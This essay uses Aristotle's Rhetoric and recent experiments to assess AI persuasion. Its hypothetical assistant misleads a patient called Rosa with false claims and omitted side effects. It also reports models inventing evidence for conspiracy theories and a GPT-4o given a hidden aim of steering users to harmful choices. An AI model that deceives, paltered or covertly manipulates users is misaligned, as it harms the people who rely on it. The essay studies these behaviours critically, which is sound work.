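Scholars of Aristotle disagree about how much this standard demands of character and emotion. Christof Rapp, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thinks Aristotle puts relevant argument at the centre of persuasion, while character and emotion mostly make hearers receptive to it. Jamie Dow thinks that for Aristotle, every means of persuasion must itself give the hearer good grounds for believing the conclusion. In *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2014), he bases this reading on the Greek word *pistis*, which is usually translated as "proof" or "means of persuasion", but which he takes to mean "proper grounds for conviction".

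Part of the dispute concerns one sentence of Aristotle's, which *Pistis and Apodeixis* (Dow, 2024) gives in translation as "We are convinced most of all whenever we take something to have been demonstrated." Rapp takes this to mean that proving a point is the most effective way to make people believe it, while Dow takes it to mean that people regard a belief as most secure when they think someone has proved it.

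Dow offers three arguments for his reading. First, Rapp's version is probably false, and Aristotle himself says that even the most exact knowledge leaves some audiences unmoved. Second, Aristotle goes on to infer that every *pistis* is a kind of demonstration, which wouldn't follow from a claim about effectiveness. Flying may be the fastest way to travel, but that doesn't make a train journey a kind of flight. Third, Aristotle soon afterwards describes the speaker's character as almost the most effective means of persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with the view that demonstration is the most effective.

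Rapp answers the last point by distinguishing what ought to be central in a sound art of rhetoric from what works best on real audiences. Dow finds this strained, but he is a party to the dispute and accepts that one sentence can't settle it.

The broader argument for Dow's reading is that cities let people speak in court and in the assembly because their speeches help citizens decide well. Dow contrasts this with cricket, where a bowler does his job by making the batsman fail. Aristotle's speaker may want to win, but he must not do it by making the judge judge badly. Dow also points out that Aristotle's list of found proofs includes laws, agreements and sworn statements but not a litigant's family or race, even though these might have helped win a verdict.

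The two readings lead to different rules for an AI:

- **Rapp's reading:** build the answer around relevant argument, and use character and emotion to help that argument get a hearing.
- **Dow's reading:** use character or emotion only where it gives the person a good reason for the conclusion.

Suppose the assistant tells Rosa, "You've spent years looking after everyone else, so now do something for yourself", and then gives her both figures, the side effects and the operator's instruction. Under Rapp's rule, this opening could be acceptable, because it prepares her to listen and the argument is still what mainly persuades her. Dow's rule excludes it, because her years of caring for others are no evidence that the drug is worth taking. Both rules allow "A stroke could leave you unable to dress yourself", which may frighten her but also tells her what she would be avoiding. Dow (2015) argues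 in *Passions and Persuasion in Aristotle's Rhetoric* that arousing an emotion can itself amount to giving proper grounds for conviction.

Rapp's rule would require evaluators to read the whole answer and judge whether argument is at its centre. Dow's would let them check it sentence by sentence, as in the three-step test. Two readers should agree more easily on whether a sentence gives a reason than on what is at the centre of an answer. A strict evaluator might make assistants cold, but the third step of the test reduces this risk, because "I'm sorry this is worrying you" suits Rosa equally well whichever choice she makes.

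Even Dow's stricter rule doesn't require honesty. In his example, a speaker praises a woman as compassionate because she often visits sick people in hospital. The speaker knows that several of them owe her money and that she goes to collect it. Dow admits this is deceptive but still counts it as a proof in Aristotle's sense, because frequent visits to the sick would give listeners a good reason to think her compassionate. A developer who adopted either rule would therefore need a separate ban on deception.

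### What the court supplied from outside the speech

Aristotle didn't expect a rule about speeches to protect jurors by itself, and the court had other safeguards. *The Principle of Fairness in Athenian Legal Procedure* (Thür, 2008) describes many of them. Officials used a water clock to give the prosecutor and defendant equal time. They assigned jurors to courts by lot on the day of the trial, so nobody knew in advance whom to bribe. They also assigned seats by lot, which stopped groups of supporters from sitting together and stirring up the other jurors by shouting.

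Thür also argues that each side had to reveal its documents and witness statements at a preliminary hearing and could not introduce new ones at the trial. At the end, the jurors voted in secret. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, each juror received two ballots, one for each side, then used one and threw the other away. A tie went to the defendant.

The opponent was probably the most important safeguard. Aristotle believed that true and just causes naturally tend to win, so he blamed a court's wrong decisions only on the speakers for the better side. This optimism makes sense only if the better side has a speaker. The table compares the court with Rosa's private chat.

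| In the Athenian court | In Rosa's chat |
|---|---|
| An opponent answered each speech. | Nobody answers the assistant unless Rosa does. |
| Both sides had equal, measured time. | The assistant can write as much as it likes, and the case against the drug has no time of its own. |
| Each side saw the other's evidence beforehand. | Rosa meets each piece of evidence for the first time as she reads it. |
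| Jurors and bystanders heard the same speeches. | Nobody else sees what the assistant tells her, and it may tell another patient something different. |
| Many jurors voted. | Rosa decides alone. |

Some of these are easier to replace than others. A developer can limit the length of a model's replies, and researchers have run a trial that held AI to human length and speed, which is relevant to how its arguments work. Outside auditors can restore a little of the public hearing by reading a sample of conversations. A vote would be wrong here because the decision is about Rosa's body, and other people have no right to outvote her.

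Rosa also has some advantages over an Athenian juror, though they help only if she uses them. She can interrupt, ask what a word means, or close the chat and call her doctor. She can also take a week to decide and change her mind afterwards, whereas Aristotle complained that courts had to decide at short notice.

### When the listener has to be the opponent

Without an opponent, Rosa is the only person in the conversation who can object. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung that tested whether people in her position do. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In both groups, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to persuade each person of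 the opposite of their original view.

People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the conversation persuaded them more. A language model wrote the replies in both groups, so the difference came from what people believed about their partner rather than from AI making better arguments.

Tomaino traces the effect to a belief that AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Some explained that an AI doesn't really hold opinions, and others that its position is fixed in advance. Someone who disagrees with a friend about morning runs has more reason to reply than she would with an AI, because she thinks the friend might change their mind and the AI won't.

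Exercise times are a low-stakes subject with no correct answer, so these studies don't show that people would argue as little about a drug, or that those who changed their minds were worse off. They do raise a problem with a common safeguard, telling users that they are talking to an AI. Users have a right to know this, but knowing it may make them less likely to object, so developers can't treat disclosure as a substitute for an opponent.

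Objecting may not help much either. MIT Sloan reports on a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. A litigant in Athens wouldn't have given way either, but the jurors could compare two speeches without having to argue themselves. Rosa would have to judge the argument while taking part in it, against an assistant that has more medical knowledge than she does and never tires. MIT Sloan advises checking the output outside the chat and having separate AI agents judge it.

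### A second AI as the opponent

Another way to replace the opponent is to have a second AI argue the other side. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend against a capable opponent looking for the flaw.

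The main early tests with language models date from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues gave two models a text that the judge couldn't read and had each defend a different answer to a question about it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, and 60% of the time with neither the text nor a debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges. These judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer, but they did clearly better than when answering alone only if the debaters had information that the judges lacked.

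Those experiments used questions with known answers on which judges had no strong feelings. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) instead had people judge contested claims about COVID-19. Their judgements were more accurate after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one. People who already held mainstream views gained more than sceptics did, so an opponent helps less when the listener is already prejudiced, much as Aristotle feared of jurors.

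Rosa is well placed to benefit from the debate, because both models would know facts about the drug that she doesn't. But her decision has no correct answer, so the debate would succeed if she understood what each choice involved. Two models from the same developer might also share a mistake, or an operator who wants her to start the drug might have instructed both.

Even a modest opponent would fill the gap left by the relevance test. If one assistant told Rosa that the drug cuts her risk by a fifth, a second could tell her the starting risk, which the first had left out. An assistant without an opponent has to tell her the starting risk itself.

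## Argument: real proof and apparent proof

"The drug cuts your risk by a fifth" passes the relevance test because it is a reason to take the drug. To judge whether it is a good enough reason, an evaluator has to look at the assistant's conclusion, the support offered for it, and whether the conclusion follows. Aristotle distinguished arguments that prove their conclusions from arguments that only seem to. His distinction matters more now that researchers have found that AI systems persuade people largely by making many factual claims, some of them false.

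### How an enthymeme works

Aristotle called a proof used in a public speech an enthymeme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word had previously meant a clever saying or a short argument containing a paradox. Aristotle required an enthymeme to have a claim and a reason from which the claim follows.

The entry also explains how to build one. A speaker who wants an audience to believe q looks for a statement p that they already believe and shows that q follows from p. If they reason properly, they will accept q, since they would otherwise have to give up p.

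In Aristotle's example, a speaker wants to show that the athlete Dorieus has won a contest with a crown as its prize. The speaker need only say that Dorieus has won at the Olympic games. Everyone in the audience knows that Olympic victors receive a crown, so they add that premise and draw the conclusion themselves.

Because of examples like this, people often define an enthymeme as an argument with a missing premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects that definition and treats Aristotle's remarks on brevity as advice about choosing premises. Aristotle warns that the audience won't believe speakers who start from premises nobody accepts yet, and will lose track of the argument if the speakers stop to prove each premise first.

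Suppose Rosa has told her assistant that she would take a daily pill for a small chance of avoiding a stroke, as long as she could change her mind. The assistant replies, "This drug prevents a stroke or heart attack in 2 people in 100 like you, and you can stop it with your doctor's advice, so it's worth trying." Rosa supplied the most important premise. She can also see that the argument assumes a short trial wouldn't bother her much. If she would hate to be dizzy even for a week, she can reject that assumption and the conclusion with it.

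Arguments about what to do are rarely certain, and Aristotle didn't expect them to be. He allowed premises that are only usually true, as long as the conclusion is no stronger. He also distinguished conclusive signs from weaker ones. If a woman is producing milk, she has recently had a baby, but a man who is breathing fast may have a fever or may have been running. A weak sign can still support a good argument if nobody mistakes it for a conclusive one. If Rosa starts the drug and her ankles swell, the assistant can fairly tell her that the drug may be the cause, but saying that it must be would claim more than the sign can prove.

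### When the accepted premise is false

An enthymeme needs premises that the audience accepts, whether or not they are true. Aristotle knew that a crowd is hard to teach, and nobody has exact knowledge of whether a city should go to war. He also believed that people have a good natural instinct for the truth, so their shared opinions would usually be a reasonable place to start.

This is a weakness when the speaker knows more than the listener. Suppose Rosa wrongly believes that most people like her have a stroke within five years. The assistant knows that the true figure is 10 in 100, even including heart attacks. It tells her, "You know what probably lies ahead, so you should start the drug now." Rosa accepts the premise, and the conclusion follows from it. The assistant hasn't said anything false about the drug, but it has used her mistake instead of correcting it.

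An evaluator would pass this argument if they checked only whether Rosa accepted the premises and whether the conclusion followed. The test must therefore also require that the premises, including those the listener supplied, be true as far as anyone can establish.

### Arguments that only seem to prove

In the second book of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle lists nine kinds of apparent enthymeme, arguments that seem to prove their conclusions but don't. His *Sophistical Refutations* covers such arguments in formal debates. The table gives four kinds from the *Rhetoric*, each with a sentence a chatbot might write.

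| What goes wrong | Aristotle's example | A chatbot's version |
|---|---|---|
| A weak sign is treated as proof | Dionysius is a thief, because he is a vicious man. | "People who are short of iron feel tired, and you feel tired, so you need iron tablets." |
| What came first is treated as the cause | Demosthenes' policy caused all the trouble, because the war came after it. | "Burglaries fell after the council put up cameras, so the cameras are working." |
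| The circumstances are missing | Paris was entitled to take Helen, because her father had let her choose. | "Members can cancel free of charge, so joining costs you nothing." |
| A list takes the place of a conclusion | "Some he saved, others he avenged, the Greeks he freed." | "It's tested, trusted and affordable, so the choice is obvious." |

Even if all thieves are vicious, some vicious people aren't thieves, and plenty of tired people have enough iron. Helen's father once let her choose a husband, but that didn't entitle her to choose again after she was married. Similarly, a gym might allow free cancellation only in the first week. In the last example, the speaker has already proved each item separately, but putting them side by side seems to prove something new.

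Every premise in these arguments could be true. If burglaries did fall, a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the figures, so the evaluator also has to ask what else could explain the fall, such as the arrest of a gang.

Aristotle's list covers faulty inferences. An argument that relies on an invented fact fails for a different reason, since its conclusion might follow if the fact were real. In both cases the listener believes she has heard a proof when she hasn't, so it is reasonable to call both apparent proof.

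### More claims, more persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom took part, and 19 models tried to persuade them on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

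The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser draws out people's own experiences. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

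Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, explained much of these differences. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the experiments. The researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, so this is a correlation, though a consistent one.

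Models that made more claims tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies.

Training a model to persuade had a similar effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had the persuader generate at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest score. Among open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Whether such training gives a model a dishonest purpose is a separate question. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which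 30% were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to explain why these models were persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information strategy. This was a weak test because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that falsehood is a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model asked for 25 facts runs out of ones that are both useful and true.

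In their 2026 experiments comparing AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this volume explains AI's advantage, using 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. Forty-three of them then returned for two practice sessions against the same AI, and it remained 4.1 points ahead.

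The researchers also limited the AI to the length and speed of a debater's writing. Normally it produced about 294 words in less than a second. Now it sent about 55 words every minute and a half, and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. People also rated it lower, especially on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned.

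The limits changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims, so this trial can't isolate the effect of the claims. Other results suggest that claims matter, since their number predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters did as well with roughly five claims per conversation as the slowed-down AI did with 12. The estimate of five is based on the effect of the coaching, which added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%.

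The people in these conversations were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. But the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later.

These results count against Aristotle's practical advice, which assumed that arguments from unfamiliar premises would fail. People accepted dozens of unfamiliar claims from a partner they knew nothing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions an exception that may explain this. Audiences accept some premises only because they find the speaker credible. A conversation full of new facts therefore depends on the speaker's character as well as the argument, even if it looks like pure argument.

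### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Aristotle expected true and just causes to win, and he also thought that true and better things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". If he is right, a persuader arguing for a falsehood should be at a disadvantage.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the theory that the American government planned the 9/11 attacks. An AI then argued for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows how many points out of 100 the average participant moved towards the AI's position.

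| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The truth had no consistent advantage when the models were free to lie. In the first two experiments, participants even said they had learned more from the AI when it argued for the conspiracy, and they rated its arguments as stronger.

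Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but left it about as good at arguing against them. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. Even when the model did promote the theory, it had only 64% of the effect of the standard version.

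GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved like this without being asked. The researchers allowed it to invent evidence, but it argued against the conspiracy in most of the conversations where it was meant to promote it, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 14 points. In those conversations, 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% to 89% for the other three models.

Aristotle claimed that the truth is easier to prove and easier to believe. These experiments seem to support the first claim, because a model that has to stick to accurate evidence has difficulty making a case for a false theory. But the truth isn't reliably easier to believe, because a speaker can always invent evidence for a false theory, and the listener can't check it during the conversation.

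Some of the other results fit Aristotle's view better. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. In the last experiment, arguments against a conspiracy also changed what people said they would post online much more than arguments for it did. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. The researchers had also told these participants that the first AI had misled them, so the correction had more help than an opponent in court would get. Even so, the result supports the view that Aristotle's optimism depends on there being an opponent to reply.

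### Apparent proof without an exploited bias

Suppose two voters each ask a chatbot about a proposed bypass. Each chatbot makes 25 plausible claims in favour of the road, and each voter finds them convincing and becomes 10 points more supportive. The first voter's chatbot makes only true claims, while the second voter's chatbot has invented eight of its claims about traffic and accidents. Only the first voter has heard a real argument for the bypass, even though the two voters' reasoning was equally sound and neither was more biased than the other.

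None of the eight manipulative cues covers invented traffic figures. El-Sayed and colleagues would still condemn the dishonest chatbot, but only because of the part of their definition about misrepresentation, which also applies to the mechanic who shows a driver another car's brake pad.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations of why more claims persuade more, and the third gives defenders of the bias-exploitation account a good reply. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. Or people may use the number of arguments as a shortcut for judging how strong a case is. If the last explanation is right, a chatbot that piles up claims is exploiting that shortcut after all.

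We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is correct. If it is the shortcut, counting arguments is like judging a restaurant by its crowd. Counting usually works, but it fails when the claims are false, repeat one another or all come from one side. An evaluator still has to check the claims to test for apparent proof, and the result of that check doesn't depend on which explanation is correct.

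Software can do much of this checking. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the claims in their 2025 experiments, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). But a tool like this rates one claim at a time, so it would give a true claim such as "Burglaries fell after the council put up cameras" the top rating even in an argument where it doesn't prove the conclusion.

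### True evidence, carefully chosen

The instruction to be accurate didn't completely stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracies. Costello and colleagues think the remaining effect came partly from paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that a minister left the country early and that her papers went missing that week, but not mention that a flood had destroyed the archive. They distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the conclusion the claims support.

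Aristotle discusses a similar case from a play about Orestes, who killed his mother because she had killed his father. The argument is that it is right for a woman who kills her husband to die and right for a son to avenge his father, so Orestes acted rightly in doing both. Aristotle replies that two right things may not make a right act when combined. He also suggests that the fallacy is one of omission, because the argument leaves out who should carry out the killing. The missing archive fits this description well, because the story about the minister is no longer convincing once the listener hears about the flood.

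It is harder to say what is wrong when the missing evidence wouldn't change the right answer. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a discussion about abortion between Anna and Bob. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some true facts about the development of the fetus that would probably make Bob doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to doubt it, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and defines it by five conditions:

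- The persuader is trying to convince someone of a particular view.
- She sincerely believes that the view is true and justified.
- She knows of true evidence that the other person might count against it.
- She deliberately leaves this evidence out, because she fears it would mislead him.
- He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Under these conditions, some ordinary behaviour doesn't count as manipulation. Anna may put her best arguments first, and if she has only two minutes she may leave out the rest. She doesn't manipulate Bob by omitting something she knows he has already heard. A barrister who presents only one side doesn't manipulate the jury either, since the jurors expect that. But Breakey counts it as omission if Anna mentions the awkward facts only in passing so that Bob won't notice them.

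Breakey argues that Bob is wronged even if Anna is right about abortion. Bob wanted to make up his mind using everything he considered relevant, and Anna's method would fail if she told him about it. He also ends up with a belief he can't defend when somebody else tells him the missing facts. Breakey accepts that an emergency might justify the tactic, but not that leading to true beliefs is enough to justify it.

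Aristotle's idea of apparent proof doesn't quite cover Anna's case. If her evidence is enough to justify her conclusion, her proof is real, and her wrong is that she withheld evidence she owed Bob. A defender of the classical test could reply that persuaders usually imply they are giving the full picture. On this view, Anna's arguments seem to show that her position is best when everything is considered, but she hasn't let Bob consider everything. This reply works well for decisions that weigh benefits against drawbacks. It works less well for questions of fact, where the omitted evidence may actually be misleading.

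An AI assistant has fewer excuses than Anna for leaving out information, because lack of time doesn't excuse a system that can write 294 words in a second. Its role is also ambiguous, like that of a doctor in another of Breakey's examples. Patients expect a doctor to recommend treatments, but also to tell them whatever would matter to their decision. Breakey's conditions about sincerity and deliberate choice are hard to apply to a model, but an evaluator can more simply ask whether the model had the information, whether this person would probably have wanted it, and whether there was room to include it.

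### More evidence than anyone can check

Suppose an assistant makes many claims, all of them true and fairly chosen. The argument is real proof, but the listener may have no practical way to check this. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, half the persuasive conversations lasted 14 minutes or less, and the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims on average. That is one claim every 23 seconds, including the time people spent reading and typing, which is too little time to look up accident statistics.

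The classical test offers little help in judging arguments that have too many premises. Aristotle advised speakers to use few premises because audiences can't follow many, but he didn't think a longer argument was dishonest. The definition of rational persuasion is more useful, since it requires reasons that the person can examine and reject. If a homebuyer receives 40 true statements about a house in one message, she can't examine most of them before she replies.

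It is sometimes acceptable for an assistant to give people a lot of information. A surveyor's report on a house may contain hundreds of claims, and buyers are glad to have it. They can read it over several days, and a good surveyor puts the serious faults on the first page. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could leave people better informed or unable to tell what matters most. The outcome depends largely on whether the assistant shows which claims its conclusion relies on. If the surveyor says that the roof needs replacing, the buyer can have a roofer check it and ignore the minor details in the report.

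### Rosa's variant B: 25 claims

In variant B of Rosa's case, the assistant makes 25 factual claims about strokes, blood pressure and the drug before telling her she should start taking it. As in the base version, it gives her both figures and tells her about the operator's instruction. But two of the 25 claims are false, and the assistant doesn't mention the side effects.

Fourteen of the claims describe the damage a stroke can do. Seven concern high blood pressure and how doctors treat it. Two give her risk with and without the drug. The two false claims are that the drug first went on sale in 1962, when it was 1974, and that it halves the risk of dementia.

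By the usual measure, the assistant has done rather well. Twenty-three of its 25 claims are true, or 92%, which is better than the 81% average in the 2025 experiments. Its messages needn't contain any of the eight manipulative cues, and all but a few of its claims are relevant to her decision. To see what is wrong, an evaluator can take the argument apart:

1. **Cross out the false claims.** The date makes no difference. The claim about dementia could be the reason Rosa agreed.
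2. **Group the claims that support the same point.** The fourteen about strokes amount to one reason, that a stroke can be terrible, and Rosa already believed that. (They may also frighten her, which is a question about emotion.) Only the two figures tell her how much the drug would help.
3. **Add what is missing.** The drug makes some people dizzy and gives some swollen ankles.
4. **Ask what follows now.** The drug is worth considering, and it makes sense for someone who cares more about a 2-in-100 chance of avoiding a stroke or heart attack than about the side effects.

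The assistant told Rosa that she should start, but its claims don't prove that. Most of the argument's 25 apparent supports were repetition or background.

If the assistant removes the two false claims, its accuracy rises to 100%. The argument is still only apparent proof, because Rosa can't weigh the drug's benefits against side effects she hasn't heard about. It also closely fits Breakey's description of rational manipulation, because taking the drug is a sensible choice but the assistant has left out true information that might put her off. Telling her about the operator's instruction doesn't excuse the omission. A customer who knows that a car salesman earns commission expects him to be enthusiastic, but she still expects him to tell her if the brakes are faulty.

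The assistant could add the side effects as claims 18 and 19 in the middle of a long message. Every statement would be true and nothing would be missing, but Rosa might overlook the side effects. An evaluator could check for this by asking test readers afterwards what the drug's side effects were. If most of them can't say, the assistant hasn't really informed them of the side effects.

Rosa's decision depends on only a few facts: her risk with and without the drug, the side effects, and whether she can stop taking it. If the assistant puts these first and offers the rest on request, she can check them all with her pharmacist in one phone call.

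## Emotion: when a feeling fits the facts

The fourteen claims about strokes in variant B may frighten Rosa as well as inform her. That isn't unfair in itself, because strokes are frightening, and someone who felt nothing on hearing about one might not have understood it. Aristotle's account of emotion helps separate fair from unfair fear, because he thought speakers arouse a feeling by getting people to believe something. Others can then check whether that belief is true.

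### How to make someone angry

Aristotle teaches speakers to arouse an emotion by starting from its definition. He defines anger, for example, as a painful desire for open revenge after an open and undeserved slight to oneself or someone close. He adds that people are always angry with a particular person, such as the politician Cleon, not with mankind in general.

A speaker who wants to make an audience angry therefore has to establish three things:

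- **The state of mind:** the hearers are in a condition in which people anger easily.
- **The target:** a particular person deserves their anger.
- **The ground:** that person has slighted them, or someone close to them, without justification.

Suppose a tenant has had no heating for a week and asks a chatbot whether to complain about her letting agent. The chatbot could make her angry by reminding her how cold and tired she is, naming the agent, and saying that he ignored three emails. But if the agent was in hospital and never saw the emails, he hasn't slighted her. Aristotle expects anger to subside in such cases, since people grow calm towards those who slighted them involuntarily, or who admit the fault and are sorry.

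The speaker doesn't have to leave the subject to do any of this. The ignored emails are a good reason to complain, and they also make the tenant angry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the *Rhetoric* points out that staying on the subject is the main advantage of Aristotle's method over the tricks in earlier handbooks.

Aristotle never sets out the theory of emotion behind this method. The entry infers only that, in his view, a person's anger and her belief that someone has slighted her rise and fall together. Some feelings don't follow beliefs in this way, as when a passenger knows that flying is safe but still trembles at take-off. If an assistant frightens a user with a false story, correcting the story afterwards may not remove the fear.

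### The bent ruler

Aristotle's advice on anger is hard to reconcile with the opening chapter of the *Rhetoric*, where he compares arousing a judge's emotions to bending a ruler before measuring with it. Yet in the next chapter he lists emotion as one of the three proper means of persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes more than a century of attempts to explain this discrepancy.

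Some early scholars thought that different people wrote the two chapters, or that a clumsy editor joined them. Friedrich Solmsen thought Aristotle wrote them at different stages of his career. Jürgen Sprute suggested that the first chapter describes rhetoric in a well-run city and the second describes what speakers need in less ideal ones. Christof Rapp thinks Aristotle was objecting to handbooks that dealt mostly with emotion, neglected argument and relied on ready-made formulas. Jamie Dow goes further and argues that Aristotle condemns only the formulas in the first chapter.

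Rapp and Dow have the stronger case. The second chapter refers back to the first chapter's remarks on emotion with no sign of a change of mind, which would be odd if the two were incompatible (though an editor could have added the reference). Their readings also explain why a formula is objectionable. A lament written in advance to suit any defendant can't be a response to what this defendant did.

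An experiment with AI suggests that emotion can distort people's judgment. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short fallacious arguments, such as that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. Language models then wrote four emotional versions of each, for instance by inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching a ferret play. The models were supposed to leave the logic unchanged, and in an earlier check they had done so 89% of the time.

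Three people judged each argument. Their average score for identifying the type of fallacy was 0.563 out of 1 on the original arguments and 14.5% lower on the emotional versions. They scored 0.283 when they felt fear, 0.437 when they felt nothing in particular and 0.528 when they felt enjoyment. The researchers didn't assign these feelings at random, so the fear may not have caused the mistakes.

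All 200 arguments were bad, so the experiment shows that emotion can hide a fault in an argument, but not that it misleads people when the argument is good. Chen and colleagues reject the common practice of treating every appeal to emotion as a fallacy, because someone in a burning house is right to be afraid.

### A test in two parts

Aristotle's analysis of anger suggests how to tell the burning house from the ferrets. An appeal to emotion is fair if it meets two conditions:

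1. The feeling responds to something true about the matter the person is deciding.
2. The strength of the feeling suits what is at stake.

Only the first condition comes from the *Rhetoric*, which never discusses whether the emotions a speaker arouses are appropriate. A speaker could follow all its advice on anger and still turn a real but trivial slight into a feud.

The second condition comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, in which a good-tempered person is angry with the right people, for the right reasons, and only as much and as long as she should be. Some modern philosophers apply similar standards to persuasion. Alan Brinton argued in the 1980s that an appeal to emotion can be reasonable if the speaker gives proper grounds for the emotion. Robert Noggle's theory of manipulation also relies on norms for what people should feel.

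Aristotle gives no scale for how angry or frightened someone should be, and there probably isn't one. An evaluator can still consider how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is, and how people react to other dangers of similar size. The condition rules out unwarranted calm as much as unwarranted panic. If a user describes crushing chest pain and an assistant tells him to relax because it's probably indigestion, the calm he feels doesn't fit the possible danger.

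The leading Roman teachers of rhetoric did not accept this limit. In Cicero's *On the Orator*, the advocate Antonius says that people decide far more often from hatred, love, anger or fear than from the truth or the law. He recalls defending Manius Aquillius, an old general on trial for extortion, by tearing open his tunic to show the jury his scars. The scars were real, but they were irrelevant to whether Aquillius had extorted money, so this appeal fails the first condition.

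Quintilian is even franker. He writes that proofs may make judges think our case is the better one, but emotion makes them want it to be, and a judge overwhelmed by emotion stops looking for the truth. He recommends this. He believed that a good man might have to mislead a court in a good cause, and he reports without disapproval that Cicero boasted that he had blinded a jury to the facts.

An operator that sincerely believes Rosa should take the drug could use the same argument to defend frightening her. But Rosa has her own sensible reasons to refuse the drug, and unlike a Roman jury, she doesn't hear an opposing advocate who is free to arouse the opposite feelings.

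### Pleasant feelings and a hidden aim

An AI with a choice of tactics may try to make people feel good more often than it appeals to fear or guilt, the usual focus of discussions of emotional manipulation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions to make. Some were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others were emotional, such as how to respond to a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, then rated them again.

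The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the model. The first had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics, including charm, guilt trips and urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Decision | Helpful version | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
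|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the helpful version and 62.3% for the hidden aim, but the gap is large either way.)

The list of tactics made no difference to these percentages, much as the instruction to use manipulative cues made little difference to Akbulut and colleagues' results on public policy. This doesn't show that a hidden aim is enough by itself, because both manipulative versions also had each participant's personality scores and were told to consider the weaknesses that went with them.

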